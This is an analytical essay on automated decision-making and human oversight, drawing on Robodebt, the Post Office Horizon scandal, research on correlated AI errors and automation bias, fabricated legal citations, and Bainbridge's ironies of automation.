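Some people appealed to a tribunal, which ruled in a number of cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department treated this fault in the rule as a series of unrelated mistakes. It corrected those people's records, didn't appeal against the rulings, and kept using averages for everyone else.

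### Horizon

From 1999, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of postmasters and employees for theft and fraud because Horizon, its accounting system, showed shortfalls in their branches. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that software faults had sometimes produced illusory gains and losses, and that a number of employees at the Post Office and at Fujitsu, the supplier, knew this.

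Unlike Robodebt's averaging, Horizon's faults appeared only occasionally. But a system that is nearly always right can still be poor evidence of theft. Suppose that in one month a system shows false shortfalls in 10 of 10,000 branches, while theft causes real shortfalls in five others. The system is right about 99.9% of branches, yet two-thirds of the shortfalls it shows are false. A court needs to know how likely a reported shortfall is to be false, and the system's overall accuracy doesn't measure that.

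English law has made it hard to challenge a machine that is consistently wrong, because courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Green (2023) points out in *Computer says guilty* that a 1984 law had instead required the prosecution to show that the computer was working. *The Post Office Horizon IT scandal and the presumption of the dependability* (2020), an article in *Digital Evidence and Electronic Signature Law Review*, traces the current rule to a 1997 recommendation by the Law Commission and calls it "absurd".

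The prosecution normally has to prove that money is missing before it can prove that someone stole it. Under the presumption that computers are reliable, Horizon's figures were enough to prove the loss unless the postmaster could show that they were wrong. Marshall (2020) writes in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* that the defendants had no means of showing this, and that the Post Office took steps to prevent them from doing so. The Court of Appeal considered 42 of the cases together in 2021. According to infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*, it held that the Post Office had disclosed too little and, by insisting that Horizon was reliable, had effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof.

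The presumption was still in force when the Inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

### Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

Neither Robodebt nor Horizon relied on a language model. An office that uses one could run it again to see whether the answer changes, or compare its answer with that of another company's model. Whether this helps depends on how often the answers are wrong on the same cases.

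In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked each model ten times to pick out the genes that met a set threshold. Under a strict threshold, GPT-5.2 and Gemini produced exactly the correct list, while Claude's shared no genes with it. In a harder task, ranking 20 borderline genes, each model gave the same answer in every run, but only Gemini's was correct. Repeating the question would not have exposed these mistakes, though comparing the models' answers would have. The test used only one dataset.

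Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied whether a model is consistent with its own earlier work, which is another kind of consistency. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered it. They compared ten models' scores on such tests with how often the models repeated a set of medical errors that clinicians had confirmed.

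The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on medical exam questions. A model with a consistency score 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This may be because a model that readily approves its own incomplete answers will look consistent. Much of the relationship came from a test of this tendency, in which the model had to justify an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judge it.

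The analysis used 440 data points, but the evidence is weaker than it may look because the pattern appeared only in comparisons between the ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a topic didn't predict mistakes on that topic. Mancoridis and Hitzig also stress that the study was observational, so making a model more consistent would not necessarily make it worse.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests more directly whether different systems share errors. It compares three language models with Jev, a classifier that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers and writes no text. All of them marked essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers checked the marks against human ones. Although Jev works so differently, the language models repeated its wrong answer in 96.0% of their 252 verdicts on 84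 of its most confident errors. The figure would have been 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models did much the same. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Some of these errors may really be disagreements about how to mark. When several people had marked an item that Jev got confidently wrong, they had usually disagreed about it. The human markers may also have followed conventions that nobody had included in the machines' instructions. For the office, though, the machines would still agree with one another and differ from the people whose standards they were meant to apply. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite earlier research on more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

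### Using one AI to check another

Suppose the welfare office buys a second program that also gets 8% of claims wrong. If the two programs' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 64 of 10,000 claims, and the clerks could check the claims where the programs disagreed. If the second program repeated 96% of the first one's errors, both would be wrong on 768. Because the programs agreed, the office might become more confident in those decisions.

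Rao and Callison-Burch tried keeping a classifier's confident verdicts and sending the remaining cases to one of the three language models. This often saved money, but it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. Combining the judges' votes didn't reliably beat the best single judge.

A checker can also make an error because it has read the first machine's output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. When the notes wrongly listed a safety check as present, the models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. When the notes wrongly listed one as missing, accuracy never fell significantly, and it often rose because the models looked for the check and found it.

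The models were thus worst at questioning the claim that nothing was wrong, which leads to errors of omission. Telling them to be more sceptical didn't reliably help. One model recovered 12 points of accuracy when it verified each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed. A second model gained less, and its gain was not statistically significant.

An office that wants one AI to check another should therefore test both on claims with known answers and count the errors they share. It should also give the checker the original file before the first program's conclusion. Even then, the checker may need different evidence. Under Robodebt, even a well-designed second program could not have worked out what someone earned in March from the annual income figure alone, but a payslip could have shown it.

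### Are consistent errors easier to correct?

Defenders of machines reply that a consistent error is easier to find and fix than the scattered errors of many people. The best example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), an audit of a commercial score that an American hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care.

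Black patients at the score that automatically qualified them for the programme had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients at the same score. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients' scores were too low. In a simulation that removed the difference in illness between Black and White patients with the same score, the Black share of the patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

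Doing this for hundreds of doctors choosing patients by their own judgement would be much harder. Researchers would have to work out how each doctor weighed the evidence, and even a doctor who accepted the findings might not manage to change.

The audit depended on the hospital having recorded patients' illnesses as well as their costs. Black and White patients with the same score cost about the same, so checking the score against costs alone would have suggested that it was fair. An office needs a record of the outcome it cares about, obtained independently of the machine. Robodebt's records could mislead because they listed people who hadn't answered a letter as owing money. In the earlier example, a careful review of 300 randomly chosen claims would find about 24 mistakes by the program, all affecting irregular earners, and about 30 by the clerks, with no obvious pattern.

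Auditors also need access to the inputs, the outputs and the rule. Obermeyer and colleagues had this access, but the defendants in the Horizon cases did not. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Auditors need the original documents as well. In 2017 the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt, accepted officials' explanations, and reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report against critics for two years.

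Finally, people need to be able to appeal to someone who can consider new evidence and overrule the machine, and the results have to reach whoever controls the rule. Under Robodebt, people could appeal to a tribunal that could consider new evidence and overturn decisions. The Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing significant rulings to senior officials' attention and publishing them so that other claimants could use them. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that reforms since then protect individuals better but remain untested against harm to whole groups.

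Robodebt's error was easy to correct once the government decided to. In November 2019 a minister announced that the department would stop raising debts solely from averages, but newspapers had been reporting the fault since December 2016.

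## When do people follow machine advice that is wrong?

A program's mistake harms nobody if the clerk notices it and overrides the recommendation, but she will miss some mistakes. When she accepts a wrong recommendation, she may be showing automation bias, or she may be following a sensible policy that happens to fail on this claim.

### Sensible reliance and automation bias

Suppose the clerk would decide 80% of claims correctly on her own, and the program decides 90% correctly. If their errors are independent, 100 claims divide up like this:

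| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone would be right | 72 | 8 |
| Clerk alone would be wrong | 18 | 2 |

If she always follows the program, she gets 90 claims right instead of 80, because she gains the 18 that only the program gets right and loses the 8 that only she gets right. If she ignored the program to get those 8 right, she would get the other 18 wrong. A manager who saw only the 8 files where she gave up a right answer might still think she had stopped using her judgement.

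The net gain from always following a machine is its accuracy minus the person's, which is 10 claims here. This holds whether or not their errors are independent, but the number of right answers the person gives up depends on how much the errors overlap. If the clerk and the program were both wrong on six claims instead of two, she would gain 14 right answers and lose 4. The number she loses therefore can't measure how well she uses the program.

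Even a good policy leads to some errors of commission, and only the avoidable ones show bias. To identify those, we need to know what other information the clerk had. Suppose that nothing in five of the eight files hinted at a mistake, but in the other three a payslip plainly contradicted the program's figure. If she had caught those three mistakes without overriding any correct recommendations, the office would have got 93 claims right. A clerk who accepts the program's figure in those three files shows bias, and so does one who has stopped opening payslips even though reading one takes a minute.

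*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), a paper on software engineering, similarly distinguishes "cognitive offloading" from "cognitive surrender", a term it takes from the researchers Shaw and Nave. Offloading means giving a well-defined task to a tool such as a spell-checker, and is usually rational. Surrender means adopting AI output with hardly any scrutiny.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

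The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s while studying pilots in highly automated cockpits. A pilot who wants to know whether an engine is on fire can check several instruments, but reading an automated alert takes much less effort. Mosier and Skitka worried that pilots would rely on the alert instead of checking the instruments. In one of their simulator studies, pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire alert, although the other instruments showed no sign of fire.

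Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and connected automation bias with complacency, the tendency to check a machine less as trust in it grows. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of software that advises doctors and proposed measuring automation bias by counting "negative consultations", in which a doctor starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors did this in 6% to 11% of cases in earlier research.

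These figures alone don't establish bias, because even the clerk who sensibly follows the program in every case has a rate of 8%. To interpret the doctors' rate, we would also need to know how often the advice corrected them and whether they could have recognised the wrong advice.

### Is wrong advice worse than no advice?

In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ready-made recommendations from ChatGPT (using GPT-4o). One group got the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the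 six cases.

Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group offered unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group offered advice with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with errors in the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

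Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source would have lowered the scores. A textbook with the same errors might have misled the physicians just as much, and that would not be called automation bias. To answer this objection, the trial would have needed a third group that received the same errors from a source they believed to be human.

The trial also lacked a group with no advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from the bad advice that the error group received on three cases with the lost benefit of the good advice that the other group received on those cases. Still, the trial shows that a course on AI and the freedom to ignore its advice didn't protect these physicians from the AI's errors.

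In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice made decisions significantly less accurate than no advice did, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection still applies, because wrong advice from a human might have had the same effect.

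The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

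| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists who ignored the suggestions would have had about the same accuracy in both columns, unless the 12 images were harder. The evidence against each wrong suggestion was also on the screen, in the mammogram. This makes automation bias a more plausible explanation than in Qazi's trial, though again we don't know whether radiologists would have resisted the same suggestions from a senior colleague.

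### Do people notice when outcomes contradict the machine?

Doctors see what happens to their patients, so they might discover that a machine is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians, a different group from the 223 professionals in the simulation. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

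The labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. The drug worked equally well for everyone in the first experiment and for nobody in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
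| "Low" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the "low" patients. This led to about seven fewer recoveries among each physician's 30 "low" patients, compared with about two fewer among the 30 "high" patients.

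The physicians' own treatment choices also made the labels look right. Because they treated more of the "high" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the "low" group. To see that the labels were useless, a physician had to leave out the untreated patients and compare the treated patients in the two groups. The welfare office could make the same mistake if its program labelled some families "likely to recover from debt" and the clerks then gave those families more help.

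Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them the AI was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The small number of patients each physician saw partly supports this defence. In the first experiment, a typical physician saw about 27 treated "high" patients and 17 treated "low" ones. With so few patients, chance could easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points or more between the two groups' recovery rates, so one physician's results couldn't rule out a real difference of the size the physicians reported.

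The mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse. A typical physician there treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and the two sets recovered at the same rate. With that much evidence, physicians should not have given a rating of 67.6 to a drug that did nothing. But people often believe in a useless drug because most people who take it get better, even when no AI is involved. The AI's labels explain only the gap between the two groups' ratings.

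### How often do experts switch from right to wrong?

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first did this unaided. Two weeks later they saw the same images with estimates from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI's estimates helped overall. They reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

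The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert moved to the AI's side of this threshold. The move corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced a mistake in 38, a negative consultation rate of about 7%. By this measure, moving to the AI's side did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. Both can be true because even a small change near 25% can move an estimate across the threshold.

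Some of the 38 mistakes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People often judge the same case differently the second time, and estimates of tumour cells are notoriously variable. An expert who said 27% one day might have said 23% two weeks later without any advice. The researchers would have needed a group that repeated the task unaided to measure how often that happens.

### Do people stop saying "I don't know"?

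The physicians and pathologists had to answer in every case, but a clerk can often say that she doesn't know and ask for more documents. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still say they don't know when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

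The researchers chose these questions because the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. In a second experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a third, the researchers also measured confidence from 0 to 100. Some participants played for money. They gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing if they declined.

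| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

With these payments, answering makes sense only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. People who played for money without the AI got 33% right and 46% wrong, so they lost about 8 cents over the six questions and would have done better to decline them all. People with the AI got 17% right and 81% wrong, and lost about 38 cents. So participants answered too readily even without the AI, and the AI made this much worse.

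People with access to the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some of them must have given up a correct answer they knew or could have worked out.

It's less clear that the participants behaved unreasonably. In most people's experience, chatbots usually get simple factual questions right, and nobody had told the participants that these questions were an exception. The researchers also tried newer models, including GPT-5.5, which often answered most of the questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. With such advice, answering more often would usually be an improvement.

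Real workplaces may also differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers compared clinical notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could tell the two sets apart only slightly better than chance, so the researchers concluded that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content. But they were looking for a general change in the notes, so they could have missed a few doctors who copied a few wrong statements.

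### What makes over-reliance more likely?

Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it doesn't fully protect them. In the mammogram experiment, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists and by 37 among very experienced ones. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Their measure of reliance runs from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), and it was .06 lower for each step up in experience, such as from under 5 years to 5–10.

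The physicians in Vinas's experiments seem to contradict this, since they made the same mistakes as members of the public had in an earlier version of the study. But their expertise was in medicine generally, and none of them knew anything about the invented disease. Skill at the specific task probably matters more than professional status, as Kahneman and Klein's account of patchy expertise suggests.

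Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on it more. The second result may only mean that people feel confident when they agree with the AI.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues found 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it, so the deadline didn't make them more frequent. The wrong estimates missed by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The experts gave the AI more weight when they were short of time (.54 against .48). Rosbach and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of which found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, and the other that they relied on it less. Someone in a hurry may copy the machine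 because that is quick, or ignore it because reading its advice takes time.

A heavy workload differs from a short deadline. A clerk with 80 files on her desk can spend as long as she likes on one claim if she takes the time from others, so we can learn little about her from a ten-second countdown. Research on automation bias has mostly linked it to people doing several things at once, as pilots do, but David Lyell and colleagues found that it also occurs when people have only one task. So a busy office may increase over-reliance, but reducing the workload won't necessarily prevent it.

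The cost of checking seems to matter too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify independently. This isn't always bias. If q is the chance that the output is wrong, H is the harm that a check would prevent, and c is the cost of the check, then checking is worthwhile only when

q × H > c

A clerk who reads every payslip but doesn't phone every employer may be applying this rule correctly. She is biased if she underestimates q because the output looks polished, or if she skips a check that takes almost no effort.

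People also use a machine's past record to judge how likely it is to be right, which can mislead them. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row, followed by suggestions that were right only 70% of the time. A system with that accuracy would get its first ten right only about 3% of the time, so the radiologists had good reason to think the system was better than it was. Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who considered the AI more reliable to follow its labels more closely, but found no such effect in their first experiment.

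A more accurate program can reduce total harm even if it makes people less careful. If a program is wrong on ten claims in 100 and a clerk catches half of its mistakes, five get through. If it is wrong on one claim and she has stopped checking, only one gets through. Her rate of over-reliance, the share of wrong advice she follows, has risen from 50% to 100%, but the claimants are better off overall. Separately, she may be unable to keep noticing mistakes this rare, and she may lose skill through lack of practice.

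The last condition is whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgement. People tend to give too much weight to the first piece of information they get, which psychologists call anchoring. If the clerk sees the program's figure first, she may adjust it too little. If she writes down her own figure first, she can compare it with the program's, but she may then keep hers even when the program is right. In most real systems the advice comes first, as it did in Vinas's experiments.

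None of these experiments compared the two orders directly, but Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether it matters that people ask for the advice. In one experiment the AI's answer appeared only on request, and in another automatically. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 2% of the questions in the first experiment and 1% in the second. Showing recommendations only when a clerk clicks a button probably won't, on its own, make the clerk more willing to admit doubt.

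### When do people ignore advice that is right?

In the example of the clerk who is right 80% of the time and the program that is right 90% of the time, the clerk would do worse by never following the program than by always following it. She would avoid eight errors of commission but miss 18 corrections. The hiring managers and clinicians who overrode good formulas too often made this kind of mistake.

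In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people who had watched a formula make forecasts, and so had seen some of its mistakes, became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the formula faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Giving up on a program after one mistake is usually unwise. A program that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten claims. A clerk who stops using it after its first mistake will usually stop within about two weeks, even if it is much better than she is.

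Later research found what looks like the opposite. When people estimate a quantity, researchers can calculate how far advice moves them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the clerk first thinks a claimant should get £100, the program recommends £140 and she settles on £120, her weight of advice is .5, because she moved £20 of the £40 towards the program's figure. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found a weight of about .45 for advice from algorithms, and called people's greater readiness to take advice from algorithms than from people "algorithm appreciation". In a study of cancer risk assessments, family doctors gave an AI's advice a weight of about .54.

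The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly after people had seen the algorithm fail, and people who haven't may expect too much of it. Logg and colleagues also found that experienced forecasters relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Expertise may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them less willing to take any advice.

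Giving a machine more weight than a person can still be giving it too little. Suppose that neither the clerk nor the program has any systematic error, that their errors are independent, and that the noise in their estimates is £20 for her and £10 for the program. The best weight for the program's advice is then

w = 20² / (20² + 10²) = .8

| Weight she gives the program | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
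| 0 (ignores it) | 400 |
| .3 (typical for advice) | 205 |
| .45 (typical for an algorithm) | 141 |
| .8 (best) | 80 |
| 1 (copies it) | 100 |

She shows algorithm appreciation when she gives the program's advice a weight of .45, but she would do better to copy the program. Researchers often treat a weight of .5 as the rational one, but it is best only if she and the program are equally accurate.

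People can also rely too little on language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access got only a small part of the possible benefit.

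Some of them may have seen the right diagnosis and rejected it. Others may never have seen it, and so had nothing to reject, because they lacked practice in questioning the model or didn't think to ask. In Qazi's trial the recommendations were already written, which may be one reason the physicians took so much notice of them.

The same people can over-rely and under-rely on the same machine. The pathologists made 38 new mistakes by moving to the AI's side of the threshold, but Rosbach and colleagues also say they were reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. Telling such a group to trust the AI less would prevent some mistakes and cause others.

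### Fabricated citations in court filings

Court records provide unusually public examples of people accepting false AI output. Language models sometimes invent court cases with plausible names and references, and people cite them in filings. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025) and more than 2,000 by November 2026 (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people who were representing themselves, often because they couldn't get a lawyer.

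The database can't show how often people rely on AI wrongly, because nobody knows how many accurate filings used AI. Some of its growth must come from wider use of AI, and some may come from judges looking harder. The database also misses many cases. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports 17 decisions that mentioned suspected fabrications on that day. It points out that courts probably fail to spot many fabrications and don't mention all of those they spot. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

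Legal citations combine several of the conditions that encourage over-reliance. They follow a fixed format that a language model can easily imitate, so a false one looks real, and no lawyer knows every past case. Charlotin told AFP, in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that the only way to know whether a citation exists is to check it. His data also suggest that time pressure makes the problem worse.

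But checking a case costs a lawyer little. If it takes five minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, each check costs $25. If a fabricated case leads to a $1,000 fine, checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of being caught with one is above 2.5%, even before counting the damage to the client and the lawyer's reputation. People without a lawyer may not know where to look a case up, or that a chatbot can invent one, so more of their mistakes are understandable.

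A Louisiana lawyer wrote a brief with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and his law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and, despite this clear warning, filed the new version without reading it through. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI, though he granted part of the motion.

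## Can a person watch over a machine that is almost always right?

The Louisiana lawyer knew that his first draft had contained fabricated quotations, so he had good reason to look for more. Someone watching a more accurate machine may have to catch a mistake after days without seeing one.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation can make this job harder. She was a psychologist at University College London, writing mainly about industrial plants that run a continuous process, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument goes roughly like this:

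1. Designers regard people as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can.
2. People get the tasks that the designers couldn't automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. After years of watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one.
4. When the operator does have to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the job takes more skill than usual.

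Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

The operators also lose mental skills. People recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators need to know the plant's current state too. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has only been watching may have to take over in seconds.

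In 1983, many of the people watching automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would lack the skills to do so. The welfare office could have the same problem. A clerk who calculated incomes herself for ten years may see at a glance that the program's figure is too low, but her successor, who has only seen the program's figures, may not.

Even an operator who only has to watch and call for help has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The plant uses a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, so the operator can't check every step in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator and the computer disagree, it isn't clear which to believe.

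That seems too strong for most office work, where checking an answer, such as a citation or an income figure, is often much easier than producing it. A housing claim can also wait until tomorrow, unlike a problem in flight. But Bainbridge's points about lost practice and failing attention don't depend on having to act within seconds.

### Why do people miss rare errors?

Citing experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

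The half-hour limit may not apply to a clerk who reviews claims, since each file is new and needs a response. But she could catch a smaller share of the program's mistakes as they became rarer, even if she never got tired. Overriding a more accurate program takes stronger evidence, so she should act on fewer of her weaker suspicions.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose she gives each file a score for how suspicious it looks. The scores average 0 when the program is right and 3 when it is wrong, and in both cases they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, she makes the fewest wrong decisions by overriding the program whenever the score is above

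1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p)/3

If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, this threshold is 3.03, and she catches 49% of the mistakes. If 0.2% are wrong, the threshold rises to 3.57, and she catches only 28%, even though she is just as attentive and as good at spotting suspicious files.

A real clerk's catch rate may fall further. She may stop opening payslips because they nearly always match. The program's makers may also have fixed its most obvious mistakes, leaving the ones that are hardest to see.

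### Can review get worse while results get better?

The table compares the workload of a reviewer who sees 500 outputs in an eight-hour day, before and after the office buys a better machine. All figures are illustrative.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 1% | 0.2% |
| Wrong outputs a day | 5 | 1 |
| Share the reviewer catches | A half | A fifth |
| Caught a day | 2.5 | 0.2 |
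| Missed a day | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Hours of review for each mistake caught | 3.2 | 40 |

The number of missed mistakes falls by about two-thirds, so the claimants are better off. But the reviewer now catches one mistake in a five-day week. If she also overrules one correct output a week, the office could stop paying for her review without getting more decisions wrong.

A smaller improvement in the machine could make the results worse. If the new machine got 0.8% of outputs wrong and the reviewer again caught only a fifth, she would miss 3.2 mistakes a day instead of 2.5. Harvard's D3 Institute similarly warns managers that people and AI together may not improve in step with the AI's accuracy. The office can rule out worse results only if the machine's error rate falls by at least the share of mistakes the reviewer used to catch. She used to catch half, so the error rate would have to halve. The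 machine would then make 2.5 mistakes a day, the same number she used to miss, so the results couldn't get worse even if she caught none.

Even a poor reviewer can warn the office that something has changed. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 5%, or 25 mistakes a day. If she still catches a fifth of them, she will find five on the first day instead of her usual one a week. She will miss the other 20, but the office will know it has a problem. This only works if the new mistakes show up in the files she reads.

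### Watching planes and cars

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco, killing three of its 291 passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reported on the crash in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The 777's autothrottle can keep the plane at a chosen speed, but the pilot flying unintentionally deactivated this speed control during the approach. The autothrottle had switched to a mode called HOLD, and the engines stayed at idle while the plane slowed down. According to NTSB slides, the plane passed through the correct descent path at about 500 feet, sinking at 1,200 feet a minute, which left the pilots about 25 seconds.

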